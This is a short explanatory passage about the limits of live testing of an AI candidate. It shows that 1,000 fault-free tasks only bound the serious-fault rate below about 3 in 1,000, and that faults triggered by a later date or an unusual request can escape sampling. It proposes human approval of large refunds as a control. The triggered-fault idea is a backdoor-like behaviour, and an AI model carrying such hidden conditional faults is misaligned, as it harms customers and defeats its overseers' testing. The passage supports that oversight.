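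A live comparison exposes real customers to the candidate, and it can still miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 random live tasks contain no serious fault, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A service that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still have almost 30 serious faults daily. The 3-in-1,000 bound holds only if later tasks resemble the sample, so it doesn't cover a fault that appears only after a certain date or in response to an unusual request. The airline can limit the damage from such faults, for example by requiring a person to approve any refund above a fixed amount.
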